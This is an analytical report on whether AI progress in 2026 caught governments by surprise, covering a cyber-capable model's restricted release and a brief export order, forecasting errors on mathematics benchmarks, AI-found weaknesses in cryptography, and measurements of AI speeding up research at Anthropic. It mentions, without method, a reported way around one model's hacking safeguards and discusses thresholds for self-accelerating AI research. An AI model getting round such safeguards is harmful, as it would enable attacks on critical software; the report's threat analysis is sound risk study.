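Anthropic had noticed signs during training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model for dangerous behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Yet Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy's thresholds covered such things as chemical and biological weapons and automated research. Mowshowitz points out that hacking was still missing from the policy's list of main risks when Opus 4.7 appeared. The company had a formal test for the beginnings of a self-improvement loop, but that test did not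 measure the ability that stopped the release.

### Project Glasswing and the June order

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to security. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

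Some partners found the model very useful. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These partners were not neutral, because they had received free access.

In early June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block hacking and other dangerous work, while Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, for a few trusted partners. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version.

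The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. Its older models, including Mythos Preview, were not affected. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law allows the government to decide who may use an AI system.

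The reasons for the order are disputed. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Secretary's letter warned of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it objected that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days.

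The government also wanted these abilities for itself. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive operations. It also claims that Mythos Preview "self-created" its hacking power, which readers could easily take to mean that the model improved itself. Anthropic's researchers say only that the skills emerged from training that people designed for other purposes.

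Whether this counts as a strategic surprise depends partly on which assumption failed. The best candidate is the belief that exploits require scarce experts and a lot of time, so organisations can fix known flaws at a moderate pace. Epoch AI thinks that wide access to models like Mythos Preview would force organisations to fix them much faster. The evidence that governments relied on this belief is indirect, and weaker than the evidence that Israel relied on early warning in 1973.

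The response was more substantial than the one to DeepSeek R1. In about two months, the US government went from letting Anthropic decide who could use its models to using export law to shut two of them down. But the order was brief, and it may have been partly due to poor relations between the company and the administration. It also applied to Mythos Preview's successors, so its link to Mythos Preview's jump is indirect.

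If this case counts as a strategic surprise, it is a stronger counterexample than R1 because the ability itself was new. The reported reasons for the order were foreign intelligence services and a way around the safeguards, and neither concerned whether AI had helped design the models.

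## Forecasts of AI in mathematics, and the cryptography findings of 2026

Few people wrote down what they expected of Mythos Preview, so it is hard to say how much it surprised them. The evidence is better in mathematics, where forecasters have been assigning probabilities since 2021 to the scores AI would reach by given dates, which lets anyone check the size and direction of their errors. Those errors hardly mattered to governments until 2026, when AI's mathematical ability began to threaten encryption, which depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

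### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. Some 60 to 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. They forecast the scores for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first year turned out like this:

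| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both lay above the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been sound and the errors independent, two or more misses out of four would still happen about 5% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the error on MATH is stronger evidence. The forecasters had expected a score of 52% in June 2025, and AI came within two points of that three years early. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, recalls that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

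Small prizes and a software limit may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The prize money came to about $80 per person per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that did not face that limit. Samotsvety gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

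The question's closing date also mattered a great deal. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If Google had waited one more day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast for 2022 would have looked slightly too high. The forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low.

Minerva was a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, made many attempts at each problem and submitted the most common answer. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt notes that it scored only 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion parameters, so that increase in size explains little of the jump.

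Much of the rest looks like an overhang. The previous record holder on MATH was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, so forecasters who extrapolated the record were relying on models far weaker than the best ones companies already had. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems where a 540-billion-parameter model already held the record, Minerva raised the best score only from 74.5% to 78.5%. AI-driven research can hardly have played a part, since the models of the time could not yet solve most competition problems for teenagers.

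### Better forecasts, and some that were too high

Steinhardt's own forecasts, made in July 2022, were good. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Forecasts from the same date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right this time but were again much too low on MMLU.

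The Metaculus crowd later became too optimistic. Its last forecast on *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had a median of 76.3% and gave only a 25% chance of a score below 70.7%. The question's rules explain some of the error, because they barred calculators and certain training data. OpenAI's method of choosing among the model's answers added about ten points, but it used data that did not qualify.

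OpenAI got the 69.6% by fine-tuning GPT-4 on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The company meant this to teach GPT-4 a tidy format, but Steinhardt suspects that it also improved the model's reasoning, and he seems to attribute about eight points of the gain to that improvement. So a model was already being trained on its own output in 2023, though people ran the process, as they later did with DeepSeek R1. Steinhardt attributes the gains on MMLU mainly to scaling.

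Other reviews have found errors in both directions. *2025 in AI predictions* looked at predictions about 2025 made from 2023 to 2025, and found that most had overestimated AI's progress. That sample leans towards optimists, because people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. A review of 69 resolved AI questions from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites an earlier study of 64 such questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that crowd forecasts overestimated the pace of progress.

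This record somewhat supports the first premise of the necessity argument. An official who checked Metaculus in the summer of 2022 would have had a fair idea of what AI could do in mathematics a year later. The large errors came from longer-range forecasts, or from people who had not yet heard about the latest result.

### Gold at the Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a longer period in a forecasting tournament. According to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", generalists who had done unusually well in earlier contests. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded other participants.

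One question was when AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

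One unlikely outcome doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. Events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, and those with a 2.3% chance about one time in 43. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. With that many questions, a few unlikely outcomes were to be expected. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on those 38 questions.

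But the superforecasters made the same kind of error on other AI questions. In the first round, they put the chance that AI would exceed 55% on MATH by 2024 at about one in twenty. AI passed that score within a year. Steinhardt blames the low forecast on their failure to foresee Minerva, and adds that some may have run out of time to update. The AI experts' forecasts were higher, perhaps simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

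People who followed the news after 2022 had more warning. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the Olympiad, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contest's time limit. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation for each question. These are the methods behind o1 and DeepSeek R1, which appeared long after the forecasting tournament ended.

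Engineers at both companies were using AI coding assistants by 2025, so AI-assisted research may have brought the date forward a little, though nobody has disclosed that it supplied the main ideas. A speedup of a few months would not explain the forecasting error, because people who gave the score such low odds would have considered even July 2026 early.

### FrontierMath's hardest tier

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to stay difficult for longer, and keeps its problems private. When it launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks explained*, a mathematics professor said at the time that he could barely solve some of them and hoped AI would score zero. His remark is weaker evidence of what people expected than the tournament's odds, because he didn't say when he thought AI would succeed.

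Scores rose from about 5% to almost 100% in fourteen months. Percentages can hide how fast a model is improving when the score is near 0 or 100, so the last column counts the problems solved for each one left unsolved:

| Model | Tier 4 score | Solved per unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Pro, autumn 2025 | 13% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, first half of 2026 | 38% | 0.6 |
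| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | about 41 |

Results on FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems give little support to the suspicion that OpenAI's models had seen the answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the hidden problems and 25% of the others. That difference is not statistically significant, but cheating would be expected to produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see.

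More computation per question explains only part of the last jump. MindStudio, which sells AI software, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% when it could reason at length and 83% when it could not write out any reasoning. Even the lower score is more than twice GPT-5.4 Pro's, so most of the improvement was in the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research on initial training and reinforcement learning, among other things.

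The ratio in the last column of the table roughly triples at the first step, quadruples at the second and then grows nearly seventyfold. This would be consistent with acceleration, but near a perfect score, one or two problems can change the ratio greatly. If GPT-6 Astra had missed three times as many problems, its ratio would have been about 13. Epoch AI had also revised the tier by then, and removing any flawed problems would have raised the top scores.

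By September 2026 the leading companies were using AI in much of their own research, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much AI contributed to this model. The Tier 4 result therefore can't show how much progress there would have been without that help. The 2022 MATH result does show progress without such help, because AI systems capable of providing it did not yet exist.

### Two famous problems in the autumn of 2026

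Benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already solved. In 2026 AI began to solve famous ones that nobody had.

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many practical problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network into parts, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a large class of problems thought to be hard is actually easy. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

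On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach himself until near the end. Computers have checked every step.

In mid-January 2026, a professional AI forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog, revisits the prediction in the summer, after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems. The forecaster first thought the prediction had clearly failed, then found the question more ambiguous. Under either reading, the forecaster had expected much less in January than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November.

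Mathematicians' expectations were changing just as fast. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October announcement. The survey shows that they were already alarmed, but it did not ask about particular theorems, so it does not show how likely they had thought these two proofs were.

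Neither proof cleanly tests whether strategic surprise requires recursive self-improvement. By then AI was speeding up the companies' own research, as METR found at Anthropic, so the models that produced the proofs may have arrived sooner. But proving a theorem is not recursive self-improvement, because the proof doesn't help build a better model. A model that reached the same mathematical ability through ordinary scaling would have arrived later but surprised mathematicians just as much.

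### The timetable for replacing encryption

Governments' plans depended on how long today's encryption would last, but not on whether the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved. Officials expected the danger to come from quantum computers, which could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers, though nobody has yet built one powerful enough to break today's encryption. To prepare, governments began moving to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different mathematics.

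US officials thought they had time to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive communications and breaks other countries' codes, allowed 13 years to change every national security system. *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, cited experts who thought a quantum computer able to break certain encryption might arrive in 10 to 20 years.

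A public sign that AI could upset this schedule came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted that month by Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world was already choosing new methods, and AI could help test them before everybody relied on them, provided it did not undermine all the hard problems at once.

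### What the companies and governments have confirmed

On December 2 the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that on the same day eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations everywhere to switch as soon as possible.

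Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the official American post-quantum standards. British cybersecurity officials had already confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and likewise saw no immediate threat.

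Both companies are restricting access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected.

Little more than that is public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government has said which systems are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Without these details, rumours spread that banks and much of the internet would be exposed within days. Some people also confused the secret findings with papers Anthropic had already published on possible weaknesses in post-quantum methods. The joint statement makes clear that the two are unrelated.

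### The reported request for a pause

The evidence that the government intervened in the research is much weaker. On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by the next day.

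In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) gave a similar account. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The administration had then asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company had complied. According to VandeHei, the companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

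On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since an agency could restrict one line of research without slowing AI in general. The companies don't mention a pause in their joint statement, but they argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that someone had proposed slowing it.

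VandeHei's claim that the companies could plausibly break encryption is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's view that the joint statement suggests their technology is not close to completely breaking any modern encryption method. They could both be right if the attack would need far more computing power than anyone is willing to use, but no public information settles the question.

### Did this surprise governments?

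The planning assumption is easier to document here than in the case of Mythos Preview, because the NSA had published a schedule that allowed until 2035 for the change. The agency now wants to speed it up immediately, for a new reason unrelated to quantum computers. Officials who judged the danger by progress in quantum computing were using the wrong measure, as Israeli analysts did in 1973.

No one has confirmed that AI has broken encryption. Such a break would be close to the surprise of timing that Langan Riekhof and Lin imagined. AI has made the old schedule look unsafe, but that is a smaller shock.

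Preparations for quantum computers also softened the surprise. New cryptographic standards were ready, and many organisations had begun to adopt them, so the government could call for faster adoption instead of inventing a replacement. As with the detection flights of 1949, officials had prepared without waiting for forecasters to agree on a date.

Private warnings also helped. If VandeHei is right, the government knew of the problem months before the public did. He also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than most people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An agency with that access is more likely to notice a dangerous ability early than one that waits for a product launch, but it must still rely on the companies to test for the ability and report what they find.

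The response was quick, but by early December it consisted mostly of instructions and appeals. Replacing encryption across a government is slow and expensive, so actually speeding it up would be a major response, but a published order to hurry does not yet prove that this has happened. The reported pause would strengthen the case if it happened, because the government would have intervened in private research to protect its own secrets and everyone else's.

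It is also unclear how much AI-driven research contributed to the secret findings. They came from unreleased models in the second half of 2026, when AI was already helping to build its successors, and the companies have withheld details that might show how much that help mattered. Mythos Preview's results from July are more useful evidence, because Anthropic attributed that model's advances to human research, and the model could already find new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. If Anthropic was right, AI could begin to threaten the mathematics behind encryption without recursive self-improvement, although the known attacks from that stage would not have forced any government to change its plans.

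## AI-assisted research at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

AI companies have withheld the details that would show how much AI contributed to the cryptography findings. Outsiders know somewhat more about Anthropic's ordinary research because the company has published its own figures and let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. These sources give the best public view of recursive self-improvement, which has partly begun. Although people still decide what to build, AI now does much of the work of building the next AI.

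### The company's own figures

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs by itself. The amount of code each engineer merged per day barely changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level.

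Claude had also become much better at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how slow the original program is, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

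In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

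Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked several models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models were improving at this kind of judgement, but the test does not show that they had become better at it than the researchers.

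### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what it might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and treat their output as a product of code and everything else:

output = code^0.5 × everything else^0.5

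If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The factor is between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It could be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and interpreting results, which the calculation leaves out.

Claude may also use more lines of code than a person would for the same job. If it uses twice as many, the eightfold rise in lines represents a fourfold rise in work done, and by the same formula research output only doubles.

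Surveys of how much AI speeds up work can also exaggerate the value of its help, because people may use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing (METR, May 2026). For example, Anthropic reports that in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Claude did not save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

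Faster coding also shifts delays to other stages of research. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it and had far more new ideas than they could pursue.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR tried to measure the effect on AI progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates:

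| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Growth of Anthropic's capabilities index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
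| Share of the current acceleration that AI causes | perhaps 80% |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

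METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

A single jump could also make the line steeper. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that the data also fit a large jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, some of the 1.9 comes from the April jump, which Anthropic attributed to human research. The unreleased models that METR added make it unlikely that the jump was the only change.

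METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas.

The estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 is a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is therefore AI-assisted research that still falls short of recursive self-improvement in the strong sense.

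The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements from training, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR quotes Anthropic's stated reason, which was that the information could help other developers go faster. The reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR on the most important points. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

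### What it takes to double the pace

A doubling of AI progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the factor at roughly 2 to 3.
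2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the necessary speedup is larger still, perhaps 10 times.

The first step depends on how much of past progress came from compute. If software and compute contributed equally, software progress has to be three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much as software, the factor is 2.5, and if it contributed almost nothing, the factor is close to 2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had dominated recent progress, which suggests a factor closer to 2 than to 3. The second step would then put the initial speedup of labour closer to 4 than to 9.

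In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but the staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

In April, Anthropic had used a very different conversion from productivity to progress. It judged that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that if people really worked 40 times as fast, progress would much more than double. Even an outsider who knew exactly how productive Anthropic's staff were would therefore have struggled to work out how fast its models were improving.

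### The August report and the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and the company's account of how close it was to that threshold changed several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

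Anthropic had updated the threshold by the time of its August *Risk Report* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to make, or expect to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

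Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the same to investors. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

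The public statement was consistent with 1.97 but equally consistent with 1.2, which would warrant a very different level of concern. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

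Three months later Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was more candid in its filings for investors. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than on its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a government that watched only those pages would have missed the news.

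The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, since that one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the evidence for the claim about research is mostly forecasts that METR was not allowed to describe. The filing does not specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when.

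### What outsiders misjudged

Public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had also typically been too high, Kaplan wrote in December. Compute is one of the few things outsiders can estimate, using chip purchases and prices. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available anywhere, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting a model. An official who still relied on that threshold would have overlooked most of the 2026 Claude models.

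Kaplan's remark also weakens guesses about what caused the jump at Mythos Preview, such as Todd's inference from its price that the model was about five times as large. It does not refute them, because "most" models allows for exceptions and a model's size is not the same as its training compute. Kaplan works for Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check his statement without the actual figures.

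The public also could not see the most advanced models. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. The trend in METR's graph depends on whether such models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump at Mythos and no change in the pace. That conclusion does not hold once the internal models are included.

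Most specialists who had made forecasts were surprised. The *AI 2027* team had published new forecasts less than three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

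How wrong they were depends on which of METR's figures is right. If AI causes 80% of the rise, a rise from 1 to 1.9 implies a speedup from AI of about 1.7. A rise from 1 to 1.4, the figure with all developers included, implies a speedup from AI of about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

Mowshowitz was not surprised, and wondered why so many others were. Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up its work, and about six weeks earlier it had published an estimate that the speedup was at least 1.5 times. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). As with DeepSeek R1, much of the warning was public, and people who were paying attention still discounted it.

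So far this has been a surprise among specialists. No government is known to have based a plan on the pace of research at Anthropic, and METR's findings have prompted no major response. The acceleration matters more for its effect on the next surprise.

### How acceleration shortens a warning

Suppose that the first visible sign of a dangerous ability appears 8 points before the ability has strategic effect, as measured on Anthropic's capabilities index. The distance is invented, but the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year is Anthropic's. The warning time in months is 8 divided by the rate, times 12:

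| Rate compared with the earlier trend | Points a year | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 6.2 months |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 21.7 | 4.4 months |
| 1.9 (METR's main figure) | 29.5 | 3.3 months |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 43.4 | 2.2 months |

An institution that needs 12 months to respond is surprised in every row. One that needs 4 months responds in time at the earlier rate of progress but too late at METR's main figure. It would be too late once progress reached about 1.55 times the earlier rate. METR's interval includes that value, so even in this simple example the evidence isn't enough to determine whether the faster institution would now be surprised.

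AI's contribution could determine whether that institution is surprised. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the rate without it would be about 1.2 times the earlier trend, and the warning would last a little over 5 months, which would give the institution time to respond. The slower institution would be surprised either way, but AI's contribution affects how late it is.

The same period of secrecy hides more progress when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Progress over six weeks is 1.8 points at the earlier rate and 3.4 points at 1.9 times that rate. If the first sign appears inside the company and the public learns of it six weeks later, outsiders have 4.8 months left at the earlier rate and 1.9 months at the faster one.

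Detecting the acceleration took much longer than any of these warnings. Anthropic's index began to rise faster around October 2025, and METR published its assessment 13 months later, after unusually good access. Measuring the next change may be harder. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

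### Amplifier or turning point

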